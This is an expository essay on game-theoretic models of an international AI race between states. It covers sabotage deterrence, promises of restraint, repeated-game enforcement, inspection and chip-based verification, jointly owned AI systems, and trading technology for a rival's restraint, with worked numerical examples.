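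Still, there are several reasons to doubt that a state would go to war over AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that superintelligence is still theoretical, and that politicians are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might also fail to eliminate the rival's programme. And it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war to stop another nuclear power from doing something that looks harmless.

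These reasons would weaken if governments could see an intelligence explosion under way. The same paper cites the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war. It also mentions Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status China disputes. An AI race could make a crisis there more likely to end in war, even if neither government had planned an attack to stop the other's research.

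### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state that would not start a war might still sabotage a rival's AI project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the threat of sabotage can deter states from trying to dominate others through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading powers. Rivals have reason to stop a project aimed at superintelligence because its owner may dominate them if it succeeds, and everyone may suffer if the owner loses control of it.

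MAIM only loosely resembles nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, when retaliating may no longer benefit it, whereas a saboteur acts before its rival has gained an advantage and benefits directly. As with racing, this benefit makes the threat more credible and the matching promise of restraint less credible. MAIM is in effect a less destructive version of the preventive attack in the ten-year example. It deters only if a state can detect a rival's bid for dominance, sabotage can stop that bid, both sides know what will provoke an attack, and the conflict stays limited.

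Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to detect a dangerous project mainly by spying. But even a spy inside a data centre may find it hard to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary business. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe argue that military and civilian uses of AI are deeply integrated and often work in the same way, so monitoring them would mean prying into a state's military and economic secrets. To separate acceptable projects from threatening ones, Hendrycks and his co-authors propose inspections, with AI systems helping to protect confidential information. Inspections would help, but they need the consent of the inspected state, so MAIM would then depend on the kind of agreement that a threat of sabotage was supposed to make less necessary.

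Researchers also disagree about whether sabotage would work. An attacker could corrupt a training run, cut off a data centre's power or bomb it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* considers it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and a developer with copies of its models elsewhere could resume work after losing a data centre. A leader that expected an attack could also hide its data centres or put them underground. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that building underground is slow and expensive, and that rivals would have time to strike before the site was ready. This is a good answer for very large sites, but a weaker one if a developer can make the decisive advances with computers it already has.

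Sabotage can be worth attempting even when it is too unreliable to deter. Suppose the two states in the ten-year example divide a total of 1 each year according to their chances of winning a war. The leader's AI project would then move 0.4 a year from the laggard to the leader, or 3.6 over nine years. If the project costs the leader 1, it is worth starting unless sabotage has more than a 72 percent chance of stopping it. If sabotage costs the laggard 0.9, including the risk of retaliation, it is worth attempting when it has more than a 25 percent chance of succeeding. Between 25 and 72 percent, the leader builds and the laggard attacks, so the result is continuing conflict rather than stable deterrence.

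The line that a rival must not cross is hard to draw, because AI improves through many small steps. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about AI systems that carry out AI research with little or no human involvement, since this is how a small lead could quickly become decisive. That is a sensible place for the line, but developers might cross it gradually. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that coding agents' large role in AI engineering may now be an early stage of that process. A vague line may still make a cautious state stop early, but it can also lead one state to attack a project that the other believed was permitted.

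Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to keep a conflict limited by making clear in advance how their responses would escalate, from spying to covert sabotage to open attacks. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. These measures would reduce the harm from a first attack, but they can't ensure that the victim limits its response in the same way. A state that loses its most valuable AI project might retaliate against power stations or satellites, and the exchange could turn into brinkmanship. Mueller also notes that the threat of punishment deters cyber sabotage and assassinations less when the victim can't tell who was responsible.

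Permanent deterrence can also be so expensive that it becomes a reason for war. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried about the cost of being ready at every moment to inflict greater losses on the Soviet Union. If the United States had to bear that cost indefinitely, he wrote, it might have to consider starting a war at the most favourable moment. States that had to monitor each other's data centres indefinitely, and keep finding new ways into them, could face a similar temptation.

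Specialists differ widely on how likely preventive conflict is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks and his co-authors among those who consider it most likely, and researchers led by Burdette among those who consider it least likely.

### Promising not to dominate

A leader could try to reassure its rivals instead of defending its projects or threatening retaliation. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might do this if it expected to develop powerful AI well before other countries. It would promise not to engage in what they call "trampling", which means using AI to threaten the survival of other states. It could still keep its lead and compete in other ways.

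Patell and Guest defend U.S. concessions to adversaries as serving the United States' own interest, because they are meant to avoid a war that would do it great harm even if it won. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning a nuclear war.

A government may have reason to make promises about AI systems that private companies are building, because it could buy the technology or take closer control of the companies. Foreign governments may also assume that it already has such control, so a company could alarm them without working for its own government. Chinese military researchers, for instance, treated Google DeepMind's achievements as an extension of American state power.

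In the ten-year example, the leader must give the laggard the whole unit in the first year and promise it a third of a unit in each of the nine later years to make peace worth 4.0 to it. By the second year, however, the leader could demand everything, because the laggard would expect nothing from a war (0.1 − 0.1 = 0). Breaking the promise would gain the leader 3 units over the nine years, or 30 percent of everything the two states divide in ten years. The promise is credible only if the leader would lose more than that by breaking it.

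Patell and Guest describe a power shift problem, in which penalties that restrain the United States today may do little to restrain it once AI has made it much richer and more powerful. A public promise, for example, exposes a president to audience costs, but voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the breach benefits them. A dominant state would also have little reason to protect its reputation abroad.

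Another difficulty, the type shift problem, is that intentions change. A government may sincerely intend to show restraint and then lose an election, or its members may become more ambitious when domination is within reach. Spending money to prove good intentions is of limited use in either case, because it can't bind a later government, and an aggressive government might spend just as much now if it expected to dominate everyone later.

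Measures that change what the leader can do are more promising. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantees" for steps that would make trampling difficult or impossible. Their broader list includes writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave, using hardware to prevent systems from having certain capabilities, and changing the rules on who may use the systems inside government or take the country to war. These measures differ greatly in strength. A government that controls its own AI models could presumably rewrite their instructions, whereas a limit built into hardware would take longer to remove. Patell and Guest consider some of the potentially more effective measures highly speculative because they depend on technology that does not yet exist.

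The task is easier if the laggard is uncertain. It may doubt that AI can bring a decisive advantage, that the leader will get there, or that the leader would use it to trample others. If the laggard thinks each of these three things has an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance of all three is about 51 percent. With the figures from the ten-year example, and if the balance of power otherwise stays as it is, a deal can hold as long as the laggard puts the chance of the large shift at no more than two in three, so an imperfect promise could be enough. But if the laggard expects the leader always to take as much as it can, the limit falls to one in six. If the laggard expects to catch up, promises only have to last until it does.

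Promises of restraint can also invite coercion, because a leader that makes concessions to avoid an attack gives its rival a motive to exaggerate how ready it is to attack. In the example, the laggard needs a third of each later year's total because it would lose 0.1 a year by fighting. If it would really lose 0.2 a year, it could expect only 3.0 from attacking in the first year, and about 0.22 a year would be enough to keep the peace. A laggard in that position would therefore gain by understating its losses from war, and the leader might have no way to check.

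If a leader gives up the ability to threaten its rivals' survival, they may also press it harder on other matters, such as trade or disputed territory. The leader can reduce this danger by keeping enough conventional and nuclear strength to defend itself. However, the same AI systems might serve for both defence and domination, and the more of them the leader keeps, the less its promise will reassure its rivals.

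## When an agreement to hold back can last

A leader that holds back alone has to trust that its rival won't use the time to catch up. When both sides hold back, each can respond to a breach by racing again. Such an agreement is self-enforcing, meaning it lasts without an outside enforcer, if each side would lose more than it would gain by breaking it. Whether that holds depends largely on how much a side could gain by racing while the other keeps its word.

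### Whether either side would want to race alone

Suppose a state is certain that its rival will hold back. If it does the same, the present balance of power continues, which is worth 1 to it. If it races, it has a chance q of winning, and winning is worth w. Racing also brings a chance r of disaster. If defeat and disaster are both worth 0, the state does better to hold back when

w × q × (1 − r) is less than 1.

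People may disagree about whether states can agree on restraint because they differ on the value of winning, the chance of winning, or the chance of disaster.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* uses a similar model of two blocs. It finds that a 10 percent risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both in an agreement if winning is worth 1.5 times the present balance and the first to break out has a 75 percent chance of winning. The simple formula gives 11 percent for the same figures. Under that formula, the risk a state must see before it prefers to hold back rises to 33 percent if winning is worth twice the present balance, or to 30 percent if winning is still worth 1.5 times the present balance but the chance of winning is 95 percent.

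Katzke and Futerman's case for a trust dilemma rests mainly on the value of winning. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, because the argument for racing depends on that claim, and they assume that states care most about survival. A state that is secure today then has little to gain by winning, so w is close to 1 and even a small risk is a reason to hold back. They expect racing to risk loss of control, war with a threatened rival, and a seizure of power at home.

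This reasoning is weaker for a state that wants more than survival. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A government with that aim would put w well above 1, and so would one that expected the present balance to collapse anyway, since security that won't last is worth less.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough. With their payoffs, holding back is worthwhile if there is at least a one in nine chance that the rival will hold back too. That figure depends on how bad mutual racing is and on the payoff for racing alone, which they put at 2. If racing alone were worth 9, the required chance would be one in two, and if it were worth 9.9, about 91 percent. The game would still be a trust dilemma, but inspections would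 have to be very good.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, show how one model can produce either game. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to develop AGI gets A and the other gets B. At equal speeds they have equal chances, but a country at the normal pace has only a chance x, below one half, of beating one that accelerates. If either accelerates, both bear an expected cost c from the added danger. Accelerating alone therefore costs a country c and gains it

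(0.5 − x) × (A − B).

The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the cost c, and in a trust dilemma if it is smaller. Suppose winning is worth A = 100, coming second is worth B = 40, and the slower country's chance of winning is x = 0.3. The dividing line is then a cost of 12. It rises to 24 if the slower country's chance of winning falls to 0.1, and drops to 6 if the country that comes second gets 70, perhaps because the winner has promised to share the technology.

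In this model, mutual racing is stable however large c is, because one accelerating country creates all of the danger and the other can't reduce it by slowing down. Tan's "suicide region" depends on the same assumption. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second racer might add to the danger, which would change the result.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. The paper then adds destabilising "wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike, each of which makes the competition worse. Cooperation can become possible once the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, proliferation and AI systems that pursue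 the wrong goals. In this model, as in the others, the case for restraint depends on how much danger the two governments see.

### How bad a disaster has to be

Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a disaster would have to be for a moratorium on superintelligence to be in each state's own interest. In their model, each state either pauses or races. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but the winner has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster that ruins both states if it raced, and no chance if it paused.

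In their model, C is the cost of a disaster. A safe win is worth 1, a disaster is worth −C, and defeat is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. If C is 2, a disaster is twice as far below defeat as a safe win is above it. The table applies their formulas to two equal states in a winner-takes-all race, then changes one belief at a time.

| What the states believe | Only racing is stable | Racing and pausing are both stable | Only pausing is stable |
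|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states, winner takes all, 15% risk | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| The loser of a safe race keeps 0.3 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |
| Technological uncertainty is twice as high | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| The risk from racing is 5% | below 2.9 | 2.9 to 5.2 | above 5.2 |
| One state has a small lead | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | above 4.3 |

In the first row, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. With greater uncertainty, the chance rises only to 68 percent, and this reduction has the largest effect in the table. A lower risk makes it more tempting to race against a pausing rival. It also narrows the middle range because, under the model's assumptions, a less reckless race is slower and so gives less of an advantage.

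The small lead in the last row gives the leader a 73 percent chance of winning if both states make the same choice. If the lead were twice as large and C were between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader would pause and the laggard would race, raising the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". An agreement between unequal states may therefore fail because of the laggard, even when the leader would hold back without an agreement.

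If a government considers disaster no worse than defeat, its C is 0 and every row of the table predicts a race. Katzke and Futerman describe an American government that thinks this way, yet they still expect restraint to be possible, because they have in mind a kind that leaves both states secure. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, two pausing states still develop superintelligence, but safely, and one of them wins. When C is 0 and the states are equal, each gets 0.5 when both pause and about 0.69 from racing while the other pauses. If a moratorium kept both states secure and each valued that security at more than 0.69, neither would want to break it. A ban that both sides expect to last may therefore be easier to keep than a pause that only postpones the contest.

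The 15 percent figure comes from surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers, depending on the question, put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more. Those answers are about AI in general, so they don't show how much of the danger comes from racing or whether a pause would remove all of it. If some danger remained after a pause, the gain from restraint would be smaller.

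Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging. They point to the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, the government AI safety institutes that followed, and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is good evidence of concern, but weaker evidence about C, which measures how much worse a disaster would be than losing to a rival, because people can worry about both. They also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, but his successor revoked it in January 2025, which shows how quickly policy can change.

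### Enforcing restraint by threatening to race again

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, two sides can sometimes keep an agreement if they deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose each gets 3 a year while both hold back and 1 a year while both race. A side that cheats gets 5 a year for as long as the other doesn't notice. Both agree to hold back until someone cheats, and to race forever after that. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

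The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a side gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. Holding back forever is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

If the other side discovers cheating after a year, cheating is worth

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that holding back is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which means

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

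The top of the fraction is what a cheater gains in the first year, and the bottom is how much better cheating is than racing. The parties would need more patience if the temptation to cheat were larger or the race were milder.

If cheating goes unseen for three years, the cheater collects 5 in each of those years before the race starts. The condition becomes δ³ ≥ 0.5, so δ has to be at least about 0.79.

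The discount factor reflects both impatience and doubt about whether the relationship will continue. Roussel and colleagues note that the American presidential cycle makes short-term decisions more important than they would be for a single rational state. If a government cared only about its own time in office and had a 30 percent chance of losing power each year, its discount factor could be at most 0.7. It would keep an agreement if its rival would discover cheating within a year, but not if discovery took three years.

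The threat to race is credible here, as in a single prisoner's dilemma. But if the sides carried it out, each would get 1 instead of 3, and they would be tempted to make a new agreement. A side that expected this to happen quickly would have less reason not to cheat. One remedy is to agree in advance on a shorter punishment. If both sides would race for two years and then return to restraint, the agreement can last if δ + δ² ≥ 1, which requires δ of at least about 0.62. A shorter race also exposes everyone to less danger.

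Short punishments matter more if inspectors make mistakes. Suppose they wrongly report a breach in 5 percent of years. A grim trigger would then have a 40 percent chance of starting a permanent race within ten years, even if nobody ever cheated.

Repetition makes restraint possible but does not ensure it, since two sides that expect each other to race will still race every year. Repetition also doesn't help if both sides know when the game will end. They would race in the last year regardless, because no punishment could follow, so the threat to race then would not deter either side from racing the year before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

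### When a cheater could win before anyone noticed

The calculation assumes that the other side can always punish a cheater later. This is doubtful for AI, because a rival might not notice the cheating until the cheater had gained a decisive strategic advantage and could no longer be punished.

Suppose that a winner keeps getting 5 a year for good, and that a cheater has a probability v of winning before the other side discovers it. If discovery takes one year, the condition for restraint becomes

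δ × (1 − v) ≥ 0.5.

If v is above one half, no amount of patience is enough to sustain restraint. If discovery takes three years and δ is 0.95, restraint fails when v is above about 42 percent. A bigger prize lowers the limit. If the winner would get 9 a year and discovery took one year, even a perfectly patient state would cheat when v was above one quarter.

Abraham and colleagues analyze a repeated version of their game in which each round has some chance of AGI arriving and ending the game. Until then, the countries earn income from less advanced AI. To isolate the effect of timing, suppose that this income is the same whatever they do. A cheater then gains an advantage only if AGI arrives in the one round before its rival responds, but it faces the danger of the resulting race until the game ends. In the earlier example, the loss from the added danger had to be at least 12 to make restraint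 stable. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, a loss of 1.2 is enough, and if the chance is 50 percent, the loss has to be at least 6.

An agreement is therefore easiest to keep while AGI seems far away and hardest just before it arrives. Abraham and colleagues assume that the chance of AGI arriving stays constant, but a real government would probably raise its estimate as AI systems improved. If both sides expected the agreement to collapse eventually, each would have less to lose by breaking it sooner.

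Restraint is also easier to sustain if competitors earn more during the race by keeping a steady pace than by all accelerating, and harder if a cheater earns a lot before the race ends. A leading AI developer can sell its best model long before anyone reaches AGI, so the temptation to cheat may be large even if the final prize is uncertain.

States can also reduce what a cheater would win. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. A state that hardened its power grid and nuclear command against AI-assisted attacks, for instance, could better withstand a rival's breakthrough. The rival would then gain less by cheating, and the state would have less reason to panic over an ambiguous report of cheating.

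### What inspectors would have to find

A state can't punish a breach it doesn't see. Another state could breach an AI agreement by secretly training a very large model, assembling chips it had not declared, or finding algorithms that let it do more with the chips it was allowed.

Large training runs leave the most visible traces. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres, which rivals could observe by satellite and other intelligence methods without permission. Rivals could also monitor energy use, supply chains and researchers' movements. Katzke and Futerman suggest adding whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips, so that one method might detect what another missed.

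A satellite can show that a data centre exists, but not what it is computing. A state that had to build a new site to cheat would probably give long warning, while one that switched an existing commercial site from serving customers to training a forbidden model might give very little. Inspectors would need access to the site or to records from its chips to detect such a switch.

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections have to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that they endanger the inspected state. Katzke and Futerman draw on this argument and accept that it rules out arms control for AI in general, because AI's military and civilian uses are so closely integrated. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, because it does not exist yet, so no army or industry relies on it, and because they think a project to build it would look different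 from most civilian work. They suggest keeping large training clusters apart from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors of the clusters would learn little about those computers.

Katzke and Futerman's optimism depends on how developers build AI. In a footnote, they concede that control would be harder if developers could spread a training run over many sites, or if better algorithms made the necessary runs much smaller. Inspectors might also struggle, as spies would, to tell such a project from ordinary business.

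Counting chips is easier than identifying training runs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes an international registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres. The paper notes that secret production is difficult because no state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. The weak point is the chips that already exist, because a government could claim to have lost some and then use them in secret. The proposal accepts that small amounts of unregistered computing power will escape control, and relies on the most powerful models needing far more.

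Algorithmic progress is the hardest to verify, because a better method may exist only in a few researchers' heads or on a laptop. It also weakens the other controls over time. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, then after three years a training run within a fixed limit on computing power could produce a model that would originally have required eight times that limit. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, and they could disagree each time about how far algorithms had advanced. A state could also obey every limit on training while collecting better methods, and then break the agreement with a head start.

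Current methods of detecting cheating are most useful against a state that has to build something large, and much less useful against one that already has the chips and needs only a short time to win. Katzke and Futerman think a lack of political will is a bigger obstacle than technology. That is plausible if governments believe racing alone would gain them little. But if they believe a few months of undetected cheating could be decisive, even willing governments would need better inspections than they have now.

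### Rules built into chips

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) are a proposal for making AI chips report on or restrict their own use. Each chip would work together with a "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could prove, for example, that the chip had not taken part in a training run above an agreed size, without revealing everything else the chip had done. It could also block forbidden computations.

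The proposal compares two kinds of agreement. Under a verification agreement, the chips only provide evidence, and states respond to a breach by other means, including leaving the agreement. Under a ruleset agreement, the chips enforce the rules and accept new ones only if all or most member states have signed them cryptographically.

A ruleset makes it hard to leave an agreement suddenly. A state that wanted to race could not remove the limits from its chips on its own and would have to manufacture new ones, which would give its rivals time to react. That delay could prevent a collapse in which everyone rushes at once to use banned methods. The ruleset would also give weaker states a lasting say in how others use AI, because stronger states could not change the rules without their signatures.

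But *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concludes that verification agreements would probably be more stable overall than rulesets, because the victim of a breach can respond at once. A ruleset might make cheating rarer but more rewarding, since a state that had secretly found a way round the restrictions could race while they still held back its rivals. It could even refuse to sign an update that would release those rivals. In the repeated game above, if the victim needed three years to respond instead of one, the discount factor needed for the agreement to last would rise from 0.5 to 0.79.

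The authors make an exception for cases where a very brief breach could be decisive, because retaliation would come too late and only a rule that prevented the breach would help. If monitoring were almost immediate, however, the cheater would have to win within perhaps a few hours, which the authors did not consider particularly plausible in 2025. The choice between an agreement that relies on retaliation and one that prevents breaches therefore depends on how quickly a state could turn forbidden computing into a lasting advantage.

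Either kind would work only if rivals trusted the chips. Ordinary commercial security might not be good enough, and a government might suspect that another had hidden a weakness in the design. People have speculated, for example, that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Under the proposal, rivals could design the guarantee processor together, or each bloc could supply its own and the chip would lock if the two processors disagreed. Using two processors might raise the extra cost from 5 percent of a chip's price to 10 percent.

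Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. They could test every guarantee processor, send devices to customers at random and take a small sample apart. If they examined one device in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. For a batch of 100, the chance falls to about 10 percent. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against secret training, which needs many chips, but a poor one against model theft, because according to the proposal, compromising a single device might be enough to copy a powerful model and run it elsewhere.

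A chip can't easily detect danger, either, because the same computation can be harmless or harmful depending on what someone does with the result. Governments would also be writing rules for technology that even its developers don't fully understand. To address these problems, the proposal combines a few firm prohibitions with a duty to share safety test results. This would require inspectors again, so rules in chips would supplement inspection more than replace it.

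Control over chips could also be abused. One version of the proposal would require a licence from a government before a chip could run. This would help with missing chips, but it would also let the government issuing the licences shut down anyone it disliked. Safeguards include requiring several states to agree, exempting personal devices, and always permitting small computations.

States would also bargain over what the chips should guarantee. A leader would prefer a guarantee of sovereignty, much like the promise Patell and Guest examine not to trample other states. A laggard may prefer a guarantee that preserves the balance of power, since a promise based on today's weapons might not cover ones nobody has thought of yet. According to the proposal, laggards will probably press for this early, while they still have military and economic leverage. The timing of negotiations could therefore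 determine both whether states reach an agreement and which guarantee they choose.

### One system with two owners

Instead of competing to build separate systems, states could also own one together. They would have to agree on whose interests it should serve and how much weight to give each. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show that a fixed split of influence is usually a mistake if the owners have different beliefs about the world.

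In one example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this second arrangement in advance, although one of them will end up with nothing.

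The result is in effect a bet. Critch and Russell prove that an arrangement must work this way if no change could help one owner without hurting the other. The system starts with some weight on each owner's interests, then multiplies each weight by the probability that owner had assigned to what the system has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become 0.9 to 0.1. The robot gives Alice everything once her share of the weight is above two thirds. If the owners have the same beliefs, the weights never change, which is the economist John Harsanyi's older result.

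Suppose that two states jointly own an AI system that at first gives their interests equal weight, and that they disagree about the pace of progress. One gives an 80 percent chance to a breakthrough in the coming year and the other gives 20 percent. If the breakthrough comes, the system then gives the first state's interests four times as much weight as the second's. After three such years, it gives them 64 times as much. Both states would have accepted this arrangement at the start, because each expected its own forecasts to be more accurate.

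Joint ownership would remove one motive for racing. Critch and Russell fear that nations unable to agree on a shared system would race to build separate ones. Bets of this kind make sharing more attractive because each owner expects to gain from the differences in belief that often prevent agreement. In the cake example, disagreement raises each owner's expected utility from 20 to 27. The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights, so the owners would still have to bargain over them, and a state that could do well by racing would demand more weight.

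Critch and Russell acknowledge that the owners must still be willing to keep the contract once the bet shows who was right. A state whose interests have almost no weight left would have a strong reason to withdraw, seize the computers or start its own project. To be self-enforcing, the contract would have to give the loser at least as much as it could get by withdrawing. This limits how far the weights can move, so a state that keeps more power outside the shared system can credibly make only smaller bets.

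The theorem also assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs, have finished persuading each other, and leave the system alone once they have chosen how it should act. Real governments might misstate their beliefs to get better terms. They would probably want to keep some control over the system, and might try to influence the events that determine the weights. For example, a state that would gain influence if progress were slow could secretly slow it down.

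Joint ownership would still require inspection, because each owner would need to know that the other was not using what it had learned from the shared system to build a private one.

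## Trading technology for restraint

A leader that wants a laggard to hold back can offer it money or something else, such as technology, in return. Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the treaty promises them access to civilian nuclear technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines whether rivals in AI could make a similar bargain. Its title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and helps countries run them safely. The paper is a preliminary draft, and GovAI, the research centre where Stafford worked, lists no later version in its *International institutions and agreements* list of papers.

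### How the model works

Two states each have a stock of knowledge about AI, and the leader has more. In each period, each state chooses whether to do research, which costs 1. Research has a fixed chance of producing one new discovery. It also has a fixed chance of causing a failure that harms both states, such as an accident or a tool that terrorists can misuse.

A state reaches transformative AI at some level of knowledge, but nobody knows that level in advance. Each time a state goes beyond what anyone knew before, its discovery has the same chance of being the decisive one. Once one state reaches transformative AI, it gains and the other loses in every later period, and neither has any further moves.

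Ordinary discoveries also produce income, which the leader keeps if only it has the discovery and splits with the laggard if both have it. Sharing an old discovery therefore costs the leader half of that income. The laggard can use the shared discovery without any risk of failure, because the leader has already learned how to make it work.

Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final discovery, which brings transformative AI. If the leader fails to share or the laggard does any research, a grim trigger ends the deal permanently.

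The leader is certain to win, and the laggard gets a steady supply of technology without paying for research. Both also suffer fewer failures, because only one of them is trying anything new.

### Why the gap has to be the right size

A large lead leaves the laggard little hope of winning, but Stafford and Trager find that this prevents a race only if ordinary discoveries bring in little income. If they bring in more, the laggard still does research for the money even when it has no hope of winning, and the leader would rather keep its discoveries to itself because it does not fear losing. A deal is then possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect.

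In the main numerical example, research has a 40 percent chance of producing a discovery in each period, and a new discovery has a 10 percent chance of being decisive. Each state that does research causes failures that lower both sides' payoffs by an average of 0.25 a period. The payoff per period is 0.9 from a discovery, 1 from winning and −4 from losing. The discount factor is 0.95. With these values, the laggard breaks the deal if it is one discovery behind, both states keep it if the gap is two, and the leader breaks it if the gap is three or more.

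Solving the model with these figures gives narrow margins. The last two columns are in units of one period's research cost.

| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from keeping the deal | Leader's gain from keeping the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 24% | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 17% | 5.8 | −0.5 |

A laggard that is only one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give it up. The leader's problem is the price. Each discovery it shares costs it 0.45 a period forever, which is worth

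0.45 × 0.95 / (1 − 0.95) = 8.55

today. For a leader too far ahead to lose, keeping the deal going is worth only about 6.4, mainly because there are fewer failures and the laggard's knowledge grows slightly more slowly than it would in a race. The leader will pay 8.55 only if the deal also protects it from a real danger of defeat.

Higher stakes can therefore make a deal possible, which is surprising because in the race models they generally make developers take more risks. If losing lowers a side's payoff by only 1 a period instead of 4, the laggard would hold back at any gap, but the leader would not share at any gap. However, higher stakes also give the laggard more reason to break the deal. If losing lowers the payoff by 6 a period, the laggard would break the deal at a gap of two, and the only gap that works is three.

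The value of ordinary discoveries matters just as much. With the other figures in the example unchanged, the results are:

| Income from a discovery, per period | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.33 | A laggard far enough behind gives up, with no deal |
| 0.33 to 0.5 | A deal holds however large the gap is, if it is large enough |
| 0.5 to about 1.03 | A deal holds only at a middle gap |
| Above about 1.03 | Both race, whatever the gap |

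The example uses 0.9, which is close to the point where no deal is possible. AI already earns its developers a lot of money, so the bottom row may be the realistic one. But nobody knows how to express the income from real AI systems in the model's units, or even how to count discoveries. Stafford and Trager suggest that in practice the leader could share everything it knew up to a certain date, or release particular advances on a schedule. Governments might manage that, but they would still have to guess whether the gap was the right size.

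The deal also divides the gains very unevenly. At a gap of two, it leaves the leader about 12.3 better off than a race would, and the laggard only 2.2. If the two could also make binding payments, the Nash bargaining solution would give each a gain of about 7.3. Stafford and Trager fix the terms at one old discovery for each new one, though a laggard that understood its position would probably ask for more. Their model therefore shows whether the sides would keep that bargain but not whether they would choose it.

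### Paying in technology or in money

A leader may be unable to buy a laggard's restraint with money, though money seems simpler than technology as a way to pay. A single large payment would fail, as it does in extortion. Regular payments can also fail, because a laggard that does no research falls further behind with each discovery the leader makes, which weakens its threat to start racing again.

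Suppose a laggard five discoveries behind would give up even without payment. Once the gap reaches five, the leader can stop paying. A laggard four behind sees that its income is about to end, so it starts racing while it still has a chance. The leader expects this and stops paying when the gap is three, which gives the laggard a reason to race at two. If both sides reason this way from the start, they never make the deal.

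Sharing technology avoids the problem because it keeps the laggard the same distance behind. Since the laggard remains dangerous, the leader always has the same reason to share the next discovery as it had to share the last one, which makes its promise to keep sharing credible.

Stafford and Trager find that offering technology secures restraint and offering money does not when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off. If discoveries are rare, payments of money may last long enough to be worth having even though they will end. For example, if each period has a 2 percent chance of a discovery, a laggard that will lose its payments after one more discovery can expect them to continue for another 50 periods.

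They also find cases where only money works. Their main example seems to be such a case when the leader is very far ahead. The leader would not share technology, but the laggard's racing would cost it about 3.7 a period and bring the laggard about 2.2 after expenses, so a payment of 3 a period would suit both. If the leader stopped paying, it would save 3 once and then lose about 7 in total from the laggard's research, whereas withholding a single discovery would save it 8.55. Money works here because it comes in smaller instalments, and because this laggard would do research however far behind it was, so its threat remains.

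Paying the laggard in money rather than technology has another advantage. As the gap between the two grows, an unexpected quarrel becomes less likely to restart the race. If a deal keeps the laggard close behind, a quarrel could restart the race at any time until the leader finishes.

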